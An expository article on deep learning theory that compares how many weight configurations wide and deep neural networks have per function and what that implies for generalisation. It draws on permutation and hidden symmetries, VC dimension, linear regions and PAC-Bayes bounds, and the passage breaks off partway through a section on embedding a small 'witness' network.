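# Whether wide or deep neural networks have more weight configurations for a given function, and what this means for generalisation

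## Weights, functions, and what it means to have more configurations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples with known answers. Most networks can match their examples with many different settings of the weights. Two very different settings can give the same outputs on every example, and often on every possible input. Only some of the settings that match the examples also give the right answers on new inputs. Deep learning theorists disagree about whether training usually ends at one of these good settings because there are so many of them, and about whether making a network wider or deeper changes how abundant they are.

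### The network and the function it computes

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer is a row of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the sum. The commonest rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are hidden layers. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, write the whole computation as a recursion:

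h₁ = W₀x + b₀

hₗ₊₁ = Wₗ σ(hₗ) + bₗ

Here x is the input, each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of biases and σ is the nonlinear rule. For a yes-or-no question, the network's answer is 1 if the final number is positive and 0 otherwise.

Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A weight configuration is one assignment of numbers to all the weights and biases. Even a small network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output has 2,001 weights and biases (320 for the first hidden layer, 1,640 for the second and 41 for the output), so each of its configurations is a point in a space of 2,001 dimensions.

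Training error is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies. Test error is the share it misclassifies among examples not used in training. Test error estimates the true risk, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define as the probability of misclassifying a fresh example from the same source. A network generalises well when its training error and test error are both low.

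*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each weight configuration to the function it computes. Many configurations compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. With ReLU units, so does doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. These changes are symmetries of the network.

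### The random-label puzzle

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one, changed nothing else, and trained the same networks again. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights, trained without the usual methods for preventing overfitting, reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures both times. On test pictures it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is about as accurate as guessing.

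Older theory guarantees good generalisation when the class of models is small. If a network can fit only a few patterns of labels, success on the training data is strong evidence of success elsewhere. These networks could fit pure noise, so the guarantee does not cover them. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that training cannot be limited to a simple subset of the functions a network can express, because such a subset would have left a high training error on the random labels. Configurations with zero training error and very high test error therefore exist, and ordinary training can find them, but on real data it mostly finds configurations with lower test error.

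Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A polynomial of order 150 behaves much the same way if the fitting procedure penalises higher-order coefficients more heavily. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but can still pass through every point when the data are pure noise. On this view, the range of functions a model can express matters less than how strongly the set-up favours some of them over others. In neural networks, this preference could come from the training method, or from the weights themselves if far more configurations give good functions than bad ones.

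### Priors, volumes, and guess and check

Weights are real numbers, so we cannot count configurations one by one. We can instead measure them using a prior, the probability distribution from which we draw the weights before seeing any data. The volume of a set of configurations is its probability under the prior. We typically draw each weight independently from a Gaussian or uniform distribution centred on zero. Under standard scaling, each weight's variance is proportional to one over the number of inputs to its layer, so that signals stay the same size as the layers get wider.

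The posterior is the prior restricted to the configurations that fit the training data and rescaled to sum to one. The most literal way to sample from it is guess and check, which draws weights from the prior, discards them if they don't fit the training data, and repeats until some do. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried this as a training method and compared it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on a few examples at a time. They reported comparable test accuracy on very small training sets, though later experimenters dispute the comparison.

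The idea behind such experiments is the volume hypothesis. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) state it in terms of the posterior, saying that among configurations that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. Guess and check does not use gradient descent, so any preference for good functions in its results must come from the network's shape and the prior. This preference is called architectural bias. Optimiser bias is the further preference that a training method adds among configurations that fit.

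Alexander and colleagues use "volume" for the posterior probability of a set, whereas Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, use it for the prior probability of fitting the data. For one network and one training set, the two usages differ only by a constant factor. That factor changes from network to network, so it matters when comparing networks of different shapes.

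Peleg and Hein estimate the fitting volume by drawing M weight configurations and counting the N that have zero training error, which gives a volume of roughly N/M. A random yes-or-no function fits n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ. At that rate, 16 examples take about 65,000 guesses and 32 examples take more than four billion. Real networks can do better or worse than this baseline, but the number of guesses needed explains why guess-and-check experiments use tiny training sets.

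### Random weights on Boolean inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the volumes of individual functions in the network described above, with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which is small enough to sample. Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible settings, so a function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers checked that the network can express almost all of them. Then they drew the weights at random up to ten billion times, using Gaussian and uniform distributions of several variances, and counted how often each string came up.

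Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, whereas if all functions had equal volume, every draw would almost certainly have produced a different one. When the functions were ranked by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable constants. Under this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws. If the curve holds for every rank, the rarest function is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely than the most common. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can show only about ten orders of magnitude.

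To find out what the frequent functions had in common, the researchers measured each string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure is based on a compression algorithm that builds a dictionary of patterns as it reads a string, and a repetitive string needs few entries. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function, gave similar results.

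A simple function does not necessarily have a large volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues appeal to a general bound, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) approximates the complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network. The bound limits the volume of complicated functions but sets no minimum for any particular simple one. It also does not prove that the volumes are unequal.

Mingard and colleagues proved this for a network with no hidden layers and no bias. Such a network with n binary inputs outputs 1 on some number t of the 2ⁿ possible input patterns, and under any symmetric prior, t is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a volume of 1/128, while the many functions that output 1 on exactly half the input patterns have a combined volume of 1/128.

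The strength of the bias depends on the prior. The choice among the distributions tested in the 2018 experiment made little difference to the overall curve, but Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, found that some changes in the variance of the initial weights weaken the bias and lead to poor generalisation. Generalisation also depends on the target function. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the small network on more complicated functions, its error on unseen inputs rose, and on random functions it did no better than guessing.

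### Wider, deeper or reshaped

That experiment kept the shape of the network fixed. The shape can change in three ways. Adding width means putting more units in each layer while keeping the number of layers the same. Adding depth means adding more layers with the same number of units in each. Reshaping means increasing one and reducing the other, so that the total number of weights stays about the same.

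Adding width and adding depth both make a network larger, but often by very different amounts. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares a small image classifier of 75,958 weights with a wider and a deeper version. The wider version doubles the width of one layer and has 151,862 weights. The deeper version adds one layer and only 324 weights. If the two versions behave differently, the cause could be their shape or the fact that the wider one has about twice as many weights.

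Reshaping a network while keeping its number of parameters roughly fixed removes that ambiguity. In the Boolean example, one could replace the two hidden layers of 40 units with a single layer of 222, which needs 1,999 weights and biases, or with five layers of 21, which need 2,038. Experiments that add width and depth separately do not settle whether a wide or a deep network is better for a given number of parameters.

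In all three cases the prior has to change too, because it must cover a new set of weights. Peleg and Hein point out that the overall scale of each layer makes no difference for guess and check with ReLU classifiers that have no biases. It can matter in other settings, so a comparison of two shapes is also a comparison of their priors.

Researchers disagree sharply about the outcome. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express every function, adding parameters should hardly change each function's probability. Wilson expects extra parameters to increase the share of the volume taken up by flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. Alexander and colleagues prove, for a simplified family of networks, that guess and check works worse in wider networks and better in deeper ones.

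### Four meanings of "more configurations"

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. One option is to count exact copies, meaning configurations that compute the same function. Reordering alone gives a hidden layer of 40 distinct units 40! arrangements. Reorderings can be counted because they are discrete, but rescaling gives infinitely many copies. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a whole layer by any positive number leaves every classification unchanged.

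For continuous families like this, one can instead ask about dimension, the number of independent directions in which the weights can move without leaving the set of solutions. Wilson gives the example of a linear model with d weights and n data points. Each independent data point imposes one equation, so once d exceeds n, the exact solutions form a flat set of dimension d − n, and every additional weight adds a direction. These added directions need not give more configurations for the same function. If the model's features are independent of one another, each function has exactly one configuration, however large d becomes, and the added directions lead to different functions, both good and bad, that agree on the training data.

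The volume of approximate solutions is a different quantity. It is the prior probability of all configurations whose function comes within a chosen tolerance of the target. A tolerance is needed because the exact solutions of an equation usually have zero volume under a continuous prior, just as a line has zero area. In the linear model, if a small error ε is allowed on each of the n points, the volume is roughly C × εⁿ. The exponent n is the number of constraints, so extra weights change the volume only through the constant C, which depends on the features and the prior. The dimension d − n can therefore grow while the volume shrinks. A yes-or-no classifier has a built-in tolerance because only the sign of its output counts, and the volumes in the Boolean experiment are of this kind.

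The fourth meaning is the fraction of the volume fitting the training data that belongs to configurations that also do well on new data. The volume hypothesis is about this fraction.

### The share that generalises

Call a configuration "fitting" if its training error is zero and "good" if its test error is below some chosen level, and let V stand for volume. The probability that a random fitting configuration generalises is

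P(good | fitting) = V(good and fitting) / V(fitting)

The volume of configurations that fit the training data and generalise well does not by itself determine their share of all fitting configurations. Suppose these good configurations take up a millionth of one network's weight space, and all fitting configurations take up a ten-thousandth. The good share is 1%. In another network, the two volumes might be a billionth and a hundred-millionth. The good configurations are a thousand times rarer there, but their share is 10%.

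Pakman and colleagues estimate both parts at once. They sort the configurations of a network by training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, and write g(A, Q) for the volume at each pair of values. Fixing A at its maximum picks out the fitting configurations, and the spread over Q shows how well they generalise. They also criticise the hypothesis itself, arguing that volume as a foundational explanation is "either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a configuration generalises depends on data outside the training set. The formula does show this dependence. Two targets that agree on every training example have the same V(fitting), but their good configurations may not overlap at all, in which case at most one of the two shares can exceed one half. A claim about the share is therefore testable only if it specifies a target or a class of targets. It must also specify a training set, since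 *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that adding data changes which solutions have large volume.

The denominator on its own does carry a guarantee. Valle Pérez and colleagues take it from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that starts from a prior. For m training examples of a yes-or-no problem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the average test error e of a draw from the posterior satisfies

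−ln(1 − e) ≤ [ln(1/V(fitting)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With 10,000 examples and δ at 1%, a fitting volume of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ keeps the average test error below 7%. There are 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 10,000 pictures yes or no, and their fitting volumes add up to one, so a random labelling has a volume of only 2⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ on average. At that volume the bound rises to about 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, so the same network can have a strong guarantee on real labels and none on random ones.

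Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to generalisation, and this bound does not provide one. The bound is tighter for functions that take up more volume in weight space, whether or not they are simple. A network whose volume lay mostly with complicated functions would get an equally good bound if the labels were complicated in the matching way. The idea that real targets tend to be simple is a separate assumption, and it is more about the world than the network.

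### Why equal multiplication cancels

If a larger network has c times as many configurations for every function as a smaller one, a random configuration that fits the training data is equally likely to generalise in both networks. This is because c multiplies both the number of fitting configurations that generalise and the total number that fit. Suppose three functions fit the training data, with 6, 3 and 1 equally likely configurations, and only the function with 6 generalises. A random fitting configuration then generalises with probability 6/10. If each function has a thousand times as many configurations, the probability is 6,000/10,000, which is the same. The volume of each function is also unchanged, because volumes are probabilities and add up to one in both networks.

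The share changes only if the factor differs from function to function. Let c_good be the average factor for the good functions that fit, weighted by their volume in the smaller network, and let c_bad be the same average for the bad functions that fit. Enlarging the network then multiplies the odds of drawing a good function by c_good/c_bad. If both averages are 10⁵⁰, the odds don't change, and if c_good is 2 and c_bad is 1, the odds double. Having more ways to reorder the units of a wide layer therefore helps generalisation only if the extra units increase the copies of good functions by a larger factor than those of bad functions that fit the same data.

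## The case that wide networks repeat each function more often

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of U different units has U! arrangements that compute the same function, where U! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to U. Units cannot trade places across layers, because each layer works on the outputs of the one before. We can reorder each layer independently, though, so a network with L hidden layers has this many arrangements:

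U₁! × U₂! × … × U_L!

Factorials grow so quickly that one large layer has far more orderings of its units than several small layers with the same total number of units. For example, in a network with 7 inputs, one output and no biases, a single hidden layer of 24 units needs 7 × 24 + 24 = 192 weights, and three hidden layers of 8 units need 56 + 64 + 64 + 8 = 192. The wide network has 24! orderings, or about 6.2 × 10²³, which is about 9.5 billion times as many as the deep network's (8!)³, or about 6.6 × 10¹³.

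Both networks have 192 weights, so their weight spaces are equally large. If each function has more copies in the wide network, there is room for fewer distinct functions. Older learning theory gives better guarantees for networks that can compute fewer functions, so the argument for width concludes that the wide network should generalise better from the same training data. A deep network should be able to compute more functions with the same number of weights, and should need more data to choose among them.

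### Counting distinct functions

Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, turn this argument into a count. They let each weight take only V different values, so that a network with W weights and biases has V^W configurations. Dividing by the number of orderings gives an estimate of how many distinct functions the network can compute:

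V^W / (U₁! × U₂! × … × U_L!)

They prove that the number of functions grows no faster than this as W increases. They conclude that, for a fixed number of weights, adding layers increases the number of functions more than adding units to each layer does.

The division is not exact, because swapping two identical units does not produce a new configuration. For example, suppose a network has one input, a hidden layer of four units and no output bias. Each unit has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight, so the network has 12 parameters. If each is either −1 or 1, there are 4,096 configurations, and dividing by 4! gives about 171. The exact count, ignoring the order of the units, is 330, which is the number of ways to choose four units from the eight possible kinds, with repeats. The estimate becomes more accurate as V grows, because identical units become rarer.

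Szymanski and colleagues compared this network with one that has two hidden layers of two units, which also has 12 weights and biases. They ran every configuration of both networks on 1,001 inputs between −1 and 1 and counted the distinct sets of outputs. They did this with ReLU and with two S-shaped activation functions, tanh (outputs from −1 to 1) and sigmoid (outputs from 0 to 1).

| Allowed values | Unit type | Functions, one layer of four | Functions, two layers of two |
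|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | ReLU | 41 | 147 |
| −1, 1 | tanh | 25 | 67 |
| −1, 1 | sigmoid | 125 | 573 |
| −1, 0, 1 | ReLU | 277 | 689 |
| −1, 0, 1 | tanh | 321 | 2,165 |
| −1, 0, 1 | sigmoid | 2,121 | 16,169 |

The deeper network computed more functions in every case, so the wide one repeated each function more often on average. With ReLU units and three allowed values, the wide network has about 1,919 configurations per function and the deep one about 771. Reordering units can account for at most 24 copies of a function in the wide network and four in the deep one, so most of the repetition has other causes. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of zero has no effect, whatever its incoming weight is.

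The advantage of width also depends on the wide network having a single hidden layer. Among networks with at least two hidden layers, a deeper and narrower one can have more orderings. The three networks in the previous section each have 7 inputs and about 2,000 weights and biases. The one with a single layer of 222 units has about 10⁴²⁶ orderings, the one with two layers of 40 has about 7 × 10⁹⁵, and the one with five layers of 21 has about 3 × 10⁹⁸. The number of weights between two hidden layers grows with the square of their width, so narrower layers can fit more units into the same number of weights. The five-layer network has 105 hidden units, while the two-layer one has 80.

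In *Degeneration phenomenon for quantized neural networks*, Milanta proves a much larger gap between configurations and functions, again for weights restricted to a fixed, finite set of values. For a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of n units, the number of configurations grows exponentially with n, but the number of functions grows only polynomially. This is because there are only finitely many kinds of hidden unit, so a wide enough layer must contain many units of the same kind. The joint effect of those units depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights.

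With two hidden layers, the logarithms grow like n² and n log n, so there is still a gap. With four or more, both grow like n², and Milanta leaves the case of three open. Widening a network therefore produces extreme repetition only if the network is shallow. The repetition also depends on the precision of the weights staying fixed as the width grows. If the weights are real numbers drawn from a continuous prior, two units almost never have exactly the same incoming weights.

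Repetition of this kind adds more configurations for some functions than for others. Suppose ten units are of the same kind and each has an outgoing weight of −1 or 1. The weights sum to 0 in 252 of the 1,024 settings, but to 10 in only one. Functions for which the ten weights cancel out therefore have many more configurations than functions for which they all have the same sign. This could raise or lower the odds of drawing a good function, depending on the target.

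### Why reordering leaves the volumes unchanged

Reordering hidden units does not change the odds of getting a good function rather than a bad one, because it multiplies the number of configurations for both by the same factor. The only exceptions are configurations with identical units, which have zero volume under a continuous prior.

In *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, Shen (2023) keeps only the configurations in which the biases of each layer are in descending order. This removes reordered copies but no functions, because we can sort the units of any configuration without changing its function. The remaining space is smaller by a factor of U₁! × … × U_L!, where Uᵢ is the number of units in hidden layer i. If all the units in a layer have the same prior, each function has the same probability whether we draw from the sorted space or the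 full one.

Shen also argues that the copies make wide networks easier to train. Suppose a training method always reaches a certain solution when the starting weights are close enough to it. Every reordering of that solution is also a solution, so if the regions around the copies do not overlap, the chance of starting close enough to any of them is the chance for a single copy multiplied by the number of copies. This is correct for a given network, but it doesn't show that the chance rises with width, because the region around each copy gets smaller as the number of weights grows.

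Suppose we add a 25th unit to the layer of 24 in the 192-weight example. The number of orderings goes up by a factor of 25, but the unit also brings eight new weights. If each new weight has a one-half chance of being close enough to its required value, the chance of starting near any one copy falls by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. The total chance of starting near a solution then falls to about a tenth of its previous value. If the new weights can take almost any value, the total chance rises instead, so the number of orderings alone does not determine the result.

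### VC dimension

The argument's other claim is that deeper networks can compute more distinct functions with the same number of weights. The oldest of several measures of how much a network can compute is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A network shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some weight configuration produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the network can shatter. If it is much smaller than the number of training examples, the training error of every function the network can compute is probably close to its true risk.

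Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and biases and L layers, including the output layer, lies between

c × W L log(W/L) and C × W L log W

where c and C are constants. At a fixed number of weights, the VC dimension can therefore grow roughly in proportion to depth. This depends on the type of unit. For units whose output is a step function, it grows like W log W whatever the depth.

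A sharper version of the upper bound also depends on how the weights are arranged across layers. It replaces L with an effective depth, the average number of layers from a weight to the output, counting the weight's own layer. In the 192-weight example, the effective depth is about 1.9 for the wide network and 2.9 for the deep one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the deep network's bound is about one and a half times the wide network's, although the deep network has twice as many layers.

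In the proof of the lower bound, this capacity comes from configurations that store many labels in each weight. Bartlett and colleagues arrange the inputs in a grid of n rows and m columns. They choose one weight for each row and write the row's m labels into that weight's binary digits. The first layer picks out the weight for the right row, and the later layers read its digits until they reach the right column. Changing only these n weights lets the network produce any labelling of the mn inputs. More layers allow the network to read more digits, so each weight can store more labels.

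These configurations are very rare. If we draw the n weights uniformly between 0 and 1, each has the right m digits with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so all of them are right with probability 2⁻ᵐⁿ, even if every other weight in the network is already correct. For a grid of ten rows and ten columns, this is about 10⁻³⁰. The average volume of a labelling is also 2⁻ᵐⁿ, whatever the network. The construction proves that a deep network can produce every labelling, but it gives no reason to think that a particular labelling has more volume in a deep network than in a wide one.

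In experiments that draw weights at random, deeper networks fit a given training set less often, as we would expect if their weight volume is spread over more labellings. But as discussed in the previous section, we cannot infer from a smaller volume of fitting weights what share of those weights generalises.

### Linear regions and typical weights

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, because its output is a linear function of the input wherever the same units are switched on. A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which this linear function stays the same. A function with more regions can have a more complicated shape.

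In a single hidden layer, each unit switches on at a boundary that is a straight line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. As Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain, U hyperplanes in d dimensions cut the space into at most

C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

regions, where C(U, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the U units. For 24 units with biases and 7 inputs, this comes to 536,155.

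Deep networks can produce many more linear pieces by folding their input. For example, the function |x| sends x and −x to the same value, so whatever the next layer computes from |x| appears on both sides of zero. Montúfar and colleagues use a layer of p ReLU units to fold a line into p segments that all map to the same interval. Each later layer can fold that interval again, multiplying the number of pieces. With one input, three layers of 8 units can produce at least 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 pieces, whereas a single layer of 24 units can produce at most 25.

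This advantage has a limit. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) find in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a deep network needs more units than inputs before it can have more regions than every shallow network with the same number of units. The 192-weight example meets this condition, but a small network that takes whole images as input may not.

All these figures are maximums. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to the weights do not destroy the regions, so configurations with many regions have a positive probability, though it may be very small. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that random weights typically give far fewer regions than the maximum.

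They count activation regions, which are sets of inputs that switch on exactly the same units. There are always at least as many of these as there are linear regions. For a network with d inputs and N hidden units, where N is at least d, they prove that the average number of activation regions per unit of volume in input space is at most

(T × N)ᵈ / d!

The constant T depends on how strongly the units respond to changes in the input and on how concentrated the distribution of the biases is. As long as T stays bounded, the limit depends on the number of units, not the number of layers. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) had already proved that the average number of regions along a straight line at initialisation grows only in proportion to the number of units.

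For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, Hanin and Rolnick predict about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and their random networks started close to that number. The folding construction could give a network of the same size more than 34 million. They then trained the random networks to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task where extra regions should help. The number of regions rose but stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value.

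The gap between possible and typical functions therefore occurs mostly in deep networks. With one hidden layer and random biases, almost every weight configuration reaches the maximum number of regions. Both networks in the 192-weight example have 24 hidden units, so with random biases added, Hanin and Rolnick's reasoning predicts roughly the same average number of regions for each. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth mainly increases the variation around the average. But the number of regions is only a rough measure of complexity, and two networks with the same number can still favour different functions.

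The choice of prior and unit can change this result. In *On the expressive power of deep neural networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) drew random networks with a weight variance of eight divided by the width, using "hard-tanh" units, which clip values to between −1 and 1. They then moved the first layer's weights around a circle and counted how many different labellings of 15 inputs appeared. The count grew exponentially with the number of layers after the first, but only slowly with width. Large weights stretch the differences between inputs at every layer, so a small change early in the network can flip many labels at the end.

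Hanin and Rolnick assume that this stretching stays limited. However, they found that the scale of the weights had little effect on the number of regions in their ReLU networks, so the clipped units may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, we cannot say how many functions a typical deep network computes without choosing a prior.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves, without counting regions, that most shapes of ReLU network have an open set of weight configurations whose functions no shallower network can compute exactly with generic weights, however wide it is. "Generic" excludes only special configurations with zero volume, while an open set has positive volume under any Gaussian prior. The wide network's exact copies of these functions therefore have zero volume, so it makes no sense to ask whether it has more of them. A sufficiently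 wide network can still approximate the functions, so the comparison has to use the volume of approximate solutions.

### Covering numbers and sample size

A covering number measures the size of the whole set of functions a network can compute, whereas linear regions describe a single function. For a tolerance ε, it is the size of the smallest collection of the network's functions such that every function the network can compute is within ε of some member of the collection on every input. A small covering number means that the network can compute few substantially different functions, so one that predicts poorly on new data is less likely to fit the training data by chance.

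Shen uses the sorted space to improve an upper bound on this number. Sorting removes no functions, so covering the smaller space is enough, which lowers the bound by a factor of U₁! × … × U_L!. In Shen's example of a layer with 128 units, the factor is about 10²¹⁵.

Guarantees about generalisation use the logarithm of the covering number, which makes the improvement much smaller than it looks. Adding biases to the 192-weight example gives each network 217 parameters. If no weight or bias is larger than 1 in size, inputs have a length of at most 1, and the tolerance is 0.01, the formula gives a bound whose logarithm is about 3,109 for the wide network and 4,248 for the deep one. Removing reordered copies lowers the logarithm by about 55 for the wide network and 32 for the deep one, so reordering accounts for only 23 of the 1,138 difference between them. Nearly all the rest arises because each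 additional layer can magnify small errors in the weights before it.

These figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the deep network has the larger covering number. Shen acknowledges that such bounds can still be too large to guarantee anything for networks with many more weights than training examples.

Yang and He (2024), in *Deeper or Wider*, ask what this difference in capacity means for the amount of data. They split a network's error into an approximation error, which is what remains even with the best possible weights, and a sampling error, which comes from having only M training examples. The networks they call wide have few layers, and the ones they call deep have few units per layer. For W weights and a target function with d inputs and n orders of bounded derivatives, the errors under the usual squared loss grow or shrink like this, if we ignore constants and logarithms:

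wide: W^(−n/d) + W/M

deep: W^(−2n/d) + W²/M

In each line, the first term is the approximation error and the second is the sampling error. Suppose n equals d and both networks have 100 weights. With 100,000 training examples, the wide network's error is about 0.011 and the deep one's is about 0.1. With 100 million examples, the wide network's error is still about 0.01, but the deep one's falls to 0.0002. The deep network can come closer to the target, but it needs more data to find the right function among the many it can compute.

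This supports the claim that wide networks do better when data are scarce. The reason is that they have fewer functions to choose from, regardless of how many weight configurations produce each one. The result also concerns the function in the class that best fits the examples, rather than a configuration drawn at random from those that fit. A deep network's extra functions will hardly affect such a random draw if their combined volume is tiny.

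### Rescaling, sign flips and hidden symmetries

Activation functions can also create symmetries. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), we can reverse the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all the weights into and out of it without changing the function the network computes. Each unit therefore has two equivalent versions, so a network with 24 hidden tanh units has 2²⁴ combinations, or about 17 million, however we divide the units into layers.

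The weights of each ReLU hidden unit can be rescaled continuously without changing the network's function. The wide and deep networks in the 192-weight example both have 24 hidden units, so neither sign flips nor rescaling favours one shape over the other.

To measure the redundancy that comes from continuous changes, mathematicians use the functional dimension. This is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) gives an example with one input, two hidden units and one output unit:

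f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1)

The network has seven weights and biases, but its functional dimension is five. Its graph has three straight pieces with slopes of −1, 1 and 2. The middle slope is the sum of the outer two because both hidden units are active on that piece. Small changes to the weights preserve this relation, so five numbers describe the function: two slopes, two points where the graph bends, and its height. The other two dimensions correspond to rescaling each hidden unit, which leaves the function unchanged.

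Grillo and Montúfar prove that this pattern holds for every ReLU network whose input and hidden layers are all at least two units wide. The maximum functional dimension is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. With biases, both networks in the running example have a maximum functional dimension of 217 − 24 = 193, so the wide and deep networks are equally efficient when each reaches that maximum.

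Most configurations of a deep network may not reach this maximum. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetry" for any redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling, and they describe four ways in which it can arise:

- A unit after the first hidden layer may never switch on. Its inputs are never negative, so if its weights and bias are all negative, its output is always zero and small changes to them have no effect.
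- Two units in neighbouring layers may never be on for the same input, in which case the weight between them does nothing.
- A later layer may output zero on all the inputs for which certain earlier weights matter, which removes their effect.
- The outputs of a layer may all lie in a flat slice of the available space. Many different settings of a unit in the next layer then agree everywhere on that slice.

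All four need at least two hidden layers. In a network with only one, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of almost every configuration.

Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight configurations for each of several network shapes and estimated their functional dimensions. They used standard scaling for the weights and small random biases. When the number of inputs was equal to the width, the share of configurations with the maximum dimension was as follows:

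| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries therefore became much more common with depth. They appeared to become rarer with width, but the wider networks also had more inputs. When Grigsby and colleagues kept the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share with the maximum dimension fell slightly. The experiment is good evidence about depth, at least for small networks, but it does not show that width alone makes hidden symmetries rarer.

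The measure is also strict, since a network with thousands of weights falls short of the maximum if even one of them is redundant. The researchers tested a finite number of inputs, so they may have missed some dimensions, which would make the true shares higher than those reported.

These results reverse part of the argument for width. A single wide layer has more reordered copies of each function, but a deep network more often has weights that we can change continuously without changing the function. Removing every unneeded unit does not always remove this freedom. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of configurations in which the weights can still move without changing the function, even though no network of the same depth with fewer units could compute it.

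Hidden symmetries, unlike reordering, apply to some functions more than others. If a unit never switches on, its weights can vary widely without changing the function, and a smaller network could compute the same function. A function that needs every unit does not allow this freedom. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that configurations with a lower functional dimension compute simpler functions, which are more likely to generalise, and that these configurations lie in flatter parts of weight space. They did not test whether their networks generalised, but if they are right, this redundancy could raise the share of functions that generalise, and it would favour depth.

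## The case that a larger network of either shape favours small solutions

If a function does not need a unit, that unit's weights are free to vary. When a small network can compute the target function, most of a large network's units are spare, so the target has far more configurations than a function that needs every unit. Several theorists argue that this is why random configurations that fit the training data often generalise, whether the large network is wide or deep.

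The argument requires a small network that computes the target function and fits inside the large one. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, call the small network a "teacher" and the large one a "student". They prove that if a narrow enough teacher exists, a random student that fits the training data usually generalises. Nobody has to find the teacher or use it in training.

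### Embedding the witness

Suppose the witness has w units in each of d layers, and the large network has W units in each of D layers, where w is less than W and d is at most D. To keep the counting simple, we can ignore biases and treat every layer as having W inputs, so the large network has W²D weights. We can build the witness into it like this:

1. Choose w units in each layer to stand in for the witness's units.
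2. Give the weights between the chosen units the same values as in the witness.
3. Set every weight from a spare unit to a chosen unit to zero, and let the output depend only on the chosen units.
4. Leave every weight into a spare unit free, because nothing the spare units compute can reach the output.
5. In the D − d extra layers, give each chosen unit a weight of 1 from its counterpart in the layer before and 0 from everything else. The counterpart's output is never negative, so a ReLU unit passes it on unchanged.

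Each chosen unit has W incoming weights, so this fixes about wWD weights out of W²D. With w = 4, W = 100 and D = 4, it fixes 1,600 weights and leaves 38,400 free.

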